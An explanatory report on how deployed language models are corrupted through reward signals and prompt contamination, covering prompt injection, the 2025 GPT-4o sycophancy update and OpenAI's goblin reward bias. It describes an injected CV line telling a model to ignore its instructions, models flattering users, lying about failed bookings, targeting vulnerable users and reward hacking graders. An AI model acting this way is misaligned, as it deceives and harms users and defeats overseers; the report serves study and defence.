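# Reward manipulation and prompt contamination in deployed foundation models

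## How a deployed model's behaviour is set, and where it can be corrupted

A foundation model is a large neural network that a company trains on a broad body of data and that many businesses then use for different purposes. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. A language model's output depends on its weights, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and on its context, which is all the text it reads before it answers. Reward manipulation damages the weights by distorting the scores that steer training, while prompt contamination brings unwanted instructions or claims into the context.

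The developer trains the model, the operator builds a product on it, and users talk to that product. Strangers are everyone else, including people whose web pages or emails the model may read. Companies label these roles differently. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, uses "developer" for the business that builds on the model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a comparable document for the Claude models, calls that business the operator.

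Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant on a developer's model. A customer asks whether she can return headphones she bought 40 days ago. The assistant looks up her order, tells her the shop accepts returns only within 30 days, and offers a warranty repair instead. That reply depends on several layers that different people built at different times.

### Training sets the weights

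In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, much of it from the public web, and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The assistant gets its English and its general notion of a warranty from this stage, but not its habit of answering questions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives the example of an early language model that receives "What is 1+1?" and continues with "What is 2+2?".

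Two more stages turn the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI describes them in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its explanation of a faulty ChatGPT update. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Each kind of score is a reward signal. One may track correctness, another safety, and another whether users like the answer. OpenAI adds that how much each signal counts relative to the others also shapes the model's final behaviour.

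In the simplest scheme, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where each r is the score on one signal and each w is that signal's weight. In an invented example, the truthful "no" to the headphone question scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for customer approval, while a false "yes" scores 0.2 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the truthful reply earns the higher reward, 0.78 to 0.34. If the weights are changed to 0.4 and 0.6, the false reply earns more, 0.62 to 0.54, and training favours the wrong answer even though nobody has entered a dishonest score.

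### The context supplies the rest

The model got this shop's 30-day limit from its context, not from training. The harness, the software around the model, assembles that context afresh for each answer.

The system prompt sits at the top and contains the operator's standing instructions. Anthropic gives the example of an airline whose system prompt says "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." The company wants Claude to follow such a line without an explanation, as a new employee would, because the airline probably has a sensible reason (it may not want to seem to be predicting delays). Claude should give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. This is reasonable, but it means that a strange line that got into the system prompt by accident will get the same benefit of the doubt if it looks harmless.

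The harness may add passages from the shop's returns policy below the system prompt, which it finds by searching a document store, along with stored memories, such as a note that this customer prefers repairs. When the model writes a request to the order database, the harness runs it and appends the tool result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Harness settings also determine which tools the model has, how long an answer can be and what happens when a conversation exceeds the model's limit. OpenAI notes that the ChatGPT software then drops part of the history, and the user may not know which part.

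| Layer | Where it acts | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Weights | Developer and its employees; strangers who publish on sites that the developer collects |
| Fine-tuning examples | Weights | Developer, its employees and crowd workers; an operator that does its own fine-tuning |
| Reward signals | Weights | Developer and its employees; users, where their ratings count in training |
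| System prompt | Context | Operator and any employee with access; some developers add instructions of their own |
| Retrieved documents | Context | Operator's employees; strangers who wrote the documents |
| Stored memories | Context, across conversations | Users; the model, through the harness; indirectly, authors of content it has processed |
| Tool results | Context | Whoever runs the tool; strangers whose text the tool fetches |
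| Harness settings | Software around the model | Operator, or the developer where it supplies the harness; their employees |

The table lists outsiders in more places than the shop might expect. Google's *Risks*, a catalogue of threats to AI systems, describes how an attacker could pollute a public data source that a developer later collects, without touching the developer's computers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists web pages, PDFs, emails and support tickets as places where an outsider can leave text that later enters a model's context. A shop's assistant reads support tickets all day. The survey also counts insiders among the possible attackers, since some employees have access to prompts, data stores, model versions and deployment settings.

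OpenAI can insert system messages that outrank the operator's, and it says the operator may not know they exist.

### What the two terms cover

Neither "reward manipulation" nor "prompt contamination" has a settled technical meaning. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) uses "contamination" for a different problem, the leaking of test material into training data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang find even the established terms too coarse, because an attacker can "poison" pre-training data, a document store, a tool description or a memory, and these call for different defences.

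Reward manipulation, in the broad sense, is any distortion of the reward signal that causes a model to learn unwanted behaviour. In feedback poisoning, an attacker does this by submitting false ratings or preferences that the developer later trains on. A developer can also do it by mistake by giving a flawed signal too much weight, as in the sums above.

Corruption can also come from the model itself. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting how its developer scores it instead of doing the intended task. Developers often use one language model to grade another, and Gipiškis and colleagues point out that such a grader may give higher scores to longer answers or to answers with a particular political slant. A model in training can then learn to exploit the grader's limits without planning to, because training makes long-winded answers more common when they score well.

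Prompt contamination occurs when unwanted instructions or claims enter a model's context. Deliberate contamination is called prompt injection. It is direct if the attacker types the instruction into the chat, and indirect if the instruction is in content that the model has to process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to assess applications. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system can hide a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.

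Mistakes also cause contamination. An employee might paste a test instruction into the live system prompt, or the search might retrieve last year's returns policy. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's list of weaknesses includes stale documents and memories that leak from one user to another. If the assistant starts promising 60-day returns, the shop's staff get the same complaints whether an attacker planted the figure or a colleague forgot to delete an old file. At first, they may not be able to tell whether the fault is in the context or the weights.

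### One stream of tokens

The model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and the database result as one sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each message begins and which role it has, such as system, user or tool, and developers train their models to give these roles different authority. Under OpenAI's rules, the company's system messages outrank the operator's instructions, which outrank the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to treat instructions in an email shared by a user as information, rather than obey them directly.

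These are trained tendencies, and no hard barrier inside the model enforces them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database can never interpret the input as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as they can SQL injection.

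Ye and colleagues tested how well the role markers work in several models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different markers and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to tell the roles apart. Because the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then relabelled the users' text in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the probe still gave that text a 76 to 88% probability of being a user's and never more than 20% of being tool output, so text that sounded like a user's registered as a user's despite its label. A related test found that text registers less as system text the later it comes in the sequence, which would help explain why long system prompts become less effective.

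All four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. David C considers the confusion inherent in the technology, whereas Ye and colleagues attribute it to the representations that models learn and leave open whether better design or training could separate the roles cleanly. That possibility is of little help to an operator choosing a system today, because a cleaner separation is still a research question.

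Researchers measure the danger by the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, that reach the attacker's goal. Each reported rate needs to specify which of these it counts, because an attacker who can try repeatedly has better odds than the rate per attempt suggests. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, a model that uses tools with some independence, by planting a command in a web page it was summarising. An attempt succeeded if the agent sent out a target file. The success rate was 2% for the group of attempts in which the command registered least as user text, and 70% for the group in which it registered most. These figures come from an experiment, so they do not show how often files are stolen in ordinary use.

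### Repairing weights and repairing context

Deleting false ratings after training does not change the model that is already running. Their effect is spread across the weights, where nobody can find it and delete it like a line of text. Until the developer goes back to an older model or trains again, every operator using that version has the same fault and cannot fix it. Google holds model creators responsible for defending against poisoned training data, but holds both creators and the businesses that use their models responsible for defending against prompt injection.

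A contaminated prompt does not change the model's weights. Once the developer removes the text, the next conversation starts without it. Editing text is also quick, so a developer can use it to limit the harm from bad weights during a slower repair. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update had made ChatGPT too eager to please. Late on a Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous model, which took around 24 hours.

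That return was a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a live system and works only if someone has kept that version. Operators can guard against surprise updates by using a pinned version, a model or software release that stays fixed under its identifier until the user chooses to move to another. But pinning the model does not stop the returns policy, the customer's stored memories or a supplier's web page from changing.

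Removing the text is also not enough if the harness has stored a copy, because a false claim in a memory or a document store comes back whenever the harness loads it. Google notes that some applications keep users' queries and the model's responses for continuous learning, so a contaminated conversation could become training data and affect the model's weights.

Actions are even harder to undo. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. If a planted instruction has led the shop's assistant to pay a refund, deleting the instruction will not bring the money back. OpenAI gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of tool use that can be difficult or impossible to reverse.

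## The April 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Complaints started right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

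This fault is usually called sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had distorted its own reward signal, and its account mentions no attacker or false ratings. It released the model because most of its tests looked good.

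### How the balance of rewards shifted

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the following Tuesday, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company gave a longer explanation on May 2. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial individually. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

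In the headphone example, new weights reversed which answer earned the higher reward. Another constructed example shows how that can happen when each change looks harmless. Suppose a user asks whether she should put her savings into the cereal cafe. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while a signal for user approval scores them 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward is R = (1 − w) × primary + w × approval, where w is approval's share of the weight.

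| Weight on approval (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Raising w from 0 to 0.2 narrows the gap but leaves the candid answer ahead, so an engineer who tests only that change may see nothing wrong. Raising w again to 0.4 puts the flattering answer ahead, because the order reverses at w = 0.375.

OpenAI did not publish its actual reward weights. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have played a part. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would test whether that signal caused the flattery, but the company's post describes no such experiment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite account. They report that teams at OpenAI examined the update's components and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This account presumably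 comes from the same internal inquiry, so it is weak independent confirmation.

OpenAI mainly attributes the sycophancy to training, but the model's context may have contributed too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a post on X by Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, saying the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI also saw cases in which a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

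### The checks before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users, with some tests of high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan is not malicious, and the question is not obviously dangerous.

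None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while, but research on related problems such as emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

Expert testers also spent time talking to the model in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but that would still raise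 concerns about the process.

The last check was an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how they respond. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' unease, and has since said this was a mistake.

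### Why an approval test misses flattery

An A/B test is a good way to find out whether a new version changes what users do, but it cannot show whether they are right to like the change. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model can do better on all three, so the flattery looks like an improvement. A larger test would then make the company more confident in the same wrong conclusion. The update had also added thumbs ratings to training, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on the ratings it had just trained it to get.

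The test users could like HH while the public complained loudly because an A/B test measures an average, whereas the people who complain online are a small and vocal group. Users may also tire of repeated compliments. OpenAI said in its first post that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta deliberately varied the weight on user approval in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's answer would get a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that users left on about 0.1% of messages. They then used the model's prediction as a reward signal with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each of the three resulting chatbots answered at least a million prompts from real users.

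Love reactions rose by 9.7% at the middle weight and 28% at the highest, compared with the version that gave them no weight. A company that chose by Love reactions alone would therefore have released the highest-weight version. But helpfulness scores, which came from a separate reward model, fell by 4% at the middle weight and 16% at the highest. The chatbot also learned to say goodbye more often, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and the highest-weight version sometimes said it turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

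Han and colleagues found that their reward model's scores predicted the change in live reactions with a correlation of 0.95 across ten model versions. They present this as a strength because it lets a company predict how users will react before a launch. It also means that an A/B test on the same reaction adds little independent evidence about whether the answers are good. The researchers recommend separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

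### Back to a version with the same fault

OpenAI monitored the new model for two days and decided by Sunday, April 27, that it had to act. It patched the system prompt that night and began the rollback on Monday, April 28. The rollback took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. All users were on an older version by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

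OpenAI described the older version it had restored, a March update called GG, as more balanced. But Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. So the rollback removed the worst of the flattery, but ChatGPT remained somewhat sycophantic.

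The harm is hard to attribute to any one version. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH cannot account for all of these cases, because it was live for only about five days and some of the conversations went on for weeks or months. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't prove that the conversation caused it. The cases are still a good reason to worry about the versions that stayed in use.

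OpenAI was slow to retire GPT-4o, partly because people loved it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI tried to replace it with GPT-5 in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after a backlash. The company announced it would retire the model for good on February 13, 2026, by which time a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits over users' suicides, breakdowns and other harm.

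### The promises and what became of them

In its two posts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat faults of behaviour, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its A/B tests;
- let some users try models in an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations;
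- give long-term user satisfaction heavy weight in how it uses feedback;
- offer a choice of default personalities.

The evidence that OpenAI kept its promises is clearest for the promise to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy results for the new models. To reduce sycophancy, the company scored answers to realistic conversations and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

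OpenAI reported these figures itself and called the traffic figures preliminary. It does not say whether it used the same grader in training and in the fixed test. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well with that grader. The traffic figures are more persuasive because they come from ordinary use, but without the starting rate, outsiders cannot tell how much sycophancy remains.

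OpenAI continued to add tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 15 ChatGPT model with an update launched on October 3 and introduces new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance. Users could also choose from personalities including "candid" and "quirky".

Evidence on the other promises is thinner. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has blocked a launch over a model's personality, since companies have little reason to announce models they never released. The commitment to long-term satisfaction also came under commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That measure does not distinguish people who return because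 the product helps them from people who return for the flattery.

### What experiments had shown, and what came later

Researchers had described the danger five months before the update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round consisted of conversations, ratings and more training. The conversations covered therapy-style talk, booking a trip, advice on risky choices and political questions.

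Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug use when a user wanted encouragement. When a booking failed, the model reported success because the simulated user could not see the error and rated good news higher.

In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test would be no better at detecting the problem, because the harmed users are too few to change the average rating much, and their high ratings raise it.

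Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of their trips instead. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to change its behaviour in therapy conversations.

It is not very surprising that a model learns to encourage drug use when simulated users reward it for doing so. The model targeted very few users and still passed the tests, which is more worrying. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, their largest model had 27 billion parameters, and they concede that their setup for the advice on risky choices was unrealistic.

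Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, looking for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared at that level in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions got more thumbs-up than the baseline. This resembles what Williams and colleagues had assumed about their gameable users, although Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm and mostly could not see what people did afterwards.

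However, people do not always prefer agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. Overall, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points depending on the dataset. This gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But for mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers, and −2.3 points in a dataset designed to study diverse values. Whether training on ratings produces flattery therefore depends on who gives the ratings and what they are rating. The paper also found that placing a user's profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models,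 which makes OpenAI's remark about memory more plausible.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to the idea that ratings are the main cause. They ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

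This is compatible with OpenAI's explanation. Yang and colleagues studied where sycophancy first comes from, while OpenAI was explaining why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the previous one. Yang and colleagues also used models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters and followed published training recipes, whereas OpenAI was drawing ratings from a product with 500 million weekly users. But if earlier stages matter as much in large models, removing the thumbs signal would have reduced ChatGPT's sycophancy without eliminating it.

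## How one reward signal spread talk of goblins across GPT-5 versions

OpenAI acted on ChatGPT's flattery within days, but it took months to explain why its newer models kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on April 29, traces the habit to a reward signal for one optional ChatGPT personality. Like the sycophancy update, this was reward manipulation that the developer caused by mistake.

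The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. It gives no starting rate, so both words may still have been very rare.

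GPT-5.4 brought a much bigger rise a few months later. Both users and staff noticed it, and OpenAI investigated again.

### Where the goblins were

The personality was called Nerdy, and its system prompt told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

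Suppose 100,000 responses contain 1,000 mentions of goblins. These totals are invented, but the ratio doesn't depend on them. Nerdy's share would be 2,500 responses and 667 mentions, or 0.267 per response. The other 97,500 responses would contain 333 mentions, or 0.00342 per response. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy responses as in the rest (0.267 / 0.00342).

OpenAI reasoned that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. The Nerdy prompt could explain some of the difference, since a model told to be playful will produce more odd imagery. But mentions of goblins seemed to increase with each release, which made OpenAI suspect its training.

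PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that mentions of goblins rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under the Nerdy personality, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default. They fell under Efficient and Professional.

### Comparing scores for the same task

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help examine rollouts, the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning. It compared rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that contained neither word. A comparison across tasks could have wrongly suggested that the scorer rewarded the word "goblin", because fantasy stories mention goblins more often than answers to tax questions do and might also score higher for other reasons.

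The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score answers with creature words higher than those without. OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or the size of the score difference, so the figure measures how consistent the bias was but not how strong.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from that of the rest of the answer. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and OpenAI wanted this signal to reward playfulness. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for making reward models less dependent on surface features, includes a stricter test. It changes only the surface features of the preferred answer in a pair, such as tone, length or formatting, and measures how much the score gap between the two answers changes.

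Suppose an answer that mentions a goblin scores 0.80 and a plain answer to the same question scores 0.60. An engineer changes "a little goblin in your code" to "a small bug in your code", and the score drops to 0.75. The goblin added 0.05, and the rest of the answer accounts for the other 0.15 of the gap. If the score had dropped below 0.60, the original answer would have outscored the plain one only because of the goblin.

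*RewardExplainer* (2026) generates candidate explanations for a reward model's choices and tests each one with changes in both directions. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if the explanation passes that test and the reward model's choice contradicts a human's.

These tests would help an engineer decide whether to repair a reward signal or drop it. They are less useful for predicting what the model will learn, because training makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that merely accompanied the good parts. In an extreme case years earlier, described in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, and the model learned to steer its text towards a wedding party whatever the prompt.

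### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But the personalities differ only in their prompts and share the same weights. Training on Nerdy answers changes those weights, and nothing in the procedure limits the effect to answers given with the Nerdy prompt.

To test whether the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI tracked creature words during training, with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. In a hypothetical example, mentions might rise from 2% to 8% of answers with the prompt and from 0.03% to 0.12% without it. Both rates quadruple, but few people reading ordinary answers would notice the increase.

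The figures from live use are less consistent with this. A rise of 3,881% is about fortyfold, while the default personality's 64% rise is a factor of only 1.64. OpenAI does not discuss the difference. The training samples without the Nerdy prompt may have been unlike ordinary ChatGPT traffic, or other training may have weakened the habit. The declines under the Efficient and Professional personalities suggest that a businesslike prompt could reduce mentions of goblins.

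The habit also spread through reused answers. The Nerdy reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so goblins appeared in more rollouts. OpenAI then used model-written rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to mention goblins even more. When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

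If a developer copies such answers into the fine-tuning data without their original prompt, the model learns to write that way by default. OpenAI does not say how often this happened.

A mild bias is enough to drive this loop. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a goblin. In each round, the model writes two answers per task, the developer keeps the one with the higher score, and training brings the model's goblin rate up to that of the kept answers. A kept answer mentions a goblin if both answers did, or if only one did and it scored higher. If the goblin answer scores higher in 60% of these mixed pairs, a goblin rate of p becomes p² + 2 × 0.6 × p(1 − p) after one round. The rate rises from 1% to about 1.2% after one round, which looks like noise, and to nearly 6% after ten.

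In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the goblin habit into two small open models to see when it spreads. They took 10,000 ordinary user requests, told a model to mention a goblin in each answer, and fine-tuned on the answers that complied, using one fixed system prompt. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under the training prompt and 39% under other prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 60% and 51%.

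When they trained under the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, however, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt. The rate of goblin mentions was 62 percentage points higher under it than under the others.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model presents when it has no other instructions. In their account, this persona also influences the model's answers under other prompts, so training under a prompt close to the default changes the persona and spreads the habit. They measured closeness by averaging each model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and comparing the averages. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four habits, the farther a training prompt was from the default, the more the habit stayed confined to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

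On this theory, goblins should have stayed mostly in answers given under the Nerdy persona. But Zhao and colleagues also found that training a habit under one persona can strengthen it under other prompts if the model already has it by default. When they trained the habit only under a distant persona, goblins appeared in 0.4% of answers under other prompts. When they trained it first under the default prompt and then under the persona, goblins appeared in 68% of those answers, up from 46% after the default training alone. If fine-tuning data had already given the ordinary assistant a slight goblin habit, later Nerdy training could have strengthened it everywhere.

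That would fit OpenAI's loop, but the match is only suggestive because the training differed. Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with a goblin in every example, while OpenAI's problem began with reinforcement learning, where goblins appeared only occasionally.

### Retiring the personality left the habit in place

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became much less common in GPT-5.4's output. Nerdy had accounted for two-thirds of the mentions, so retiring it would be expected to leave one-third. But this only stopped the personality's prompt from entering the context and did not change GPT-5.4's trained weights.

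OpenAI also removed the faulty reward signal from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. Although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, the model still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the talk of goblins immediately, so OpenAI added a line to the tool's system prompt. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted it on April 28: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are unambiguously relevant. People had found the line in files that OpenAI posted on GitHub, and it appeared twice in the prompt, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

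An instruction like this works only where the harness includes it. *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem*, in The Indian Express, reports that the first people to notice the pattern were running the model through OpenClaw, a tool for delegating tasks to AI agents. One wrote that the model couldn't stop calling bugs "gremlins" and "goblins". *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that the voting site Arena plotted the creature words across GPT models in its own traffic. Arena said the phenomenon was real and that it had no instruction suppressing the words. Its data is useful outside evidence because nearly all the other figures on the GPT models come from OpenAI. The company also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the goblins back.

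Instructions may also fail to cancel what a model has learned. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests and then gave it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. It still accepted 26% of them, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt.

PC Gamer called the Codex instruction a band-aid and asked whether the root cause remained, which it did in GPT-5.5. OpenAI made a more lasting fix by changing how it trained later models, but its post gives no goblin counts for any of them. Filtering by word is also crude, because a model with a playful style could start overusing other words that aren't on the list.

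Zhao and colleagues tested a repair that needs no list. During training, they penalised the model whenever its answers under the default prompt drifted from those of the original model. The share of answers mentioning goblins under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 51% to 6% in Llama, while goblins stayed at least as common under the training prompt. A developer could use this penalty to confine a quirk to one personality without knowing in advance what the quirk will be. But the penalty has to be applied during training, so it could not have helped with a finished GPT-5.5.

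### Habits that no word search would find

The goblins did little harm beyond annoying some people, and they were very easy to find because "goblin" is a rare word that readers remember and software can count. Even so, OpenAI did not connect the rise it measured in November to the Nerdy personality until after GPT-5.4. A reward signal that slightly favoured a confident guess over an honest "I don't know" could feed the same loop, and the resulting habit would be harder to find because there would be no odd word to search for.

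Paired outputs can also expose such a bias if someone suspects it and can sort the answers accordingly. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that reduces the need to guess by searching labelled text for features that predict the label. On RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences between answers, it found known biases involving length, formatting and the wording of refusals without anyone specifying them in advance. In the mathematics questions, an opening in the style of a teacher predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did. The search examined only the preference data, so it did not test whether any reward model had learned these biases.

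Some evidence suggests that harmful habits can leak in the same way. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the same arbitrary session number in the system message. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance. It gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or ill-intentioned ones, 57% of the time with the session number and 49% under other prompts.

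That experiment used plainly bad advice and a small model, so it does not show how often a slight bias in a reward causes harm in a commercial product, and neither does the goblin case. Developers test for many kinds of harm, so they might find a dangerous habit sooner than a whimsical one. But OpenAI included "goblin" in its first check only because one researcher had happened to see a few, and nobody knows how many other habits went unnoticed.

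## Poisoning a model through user ratings

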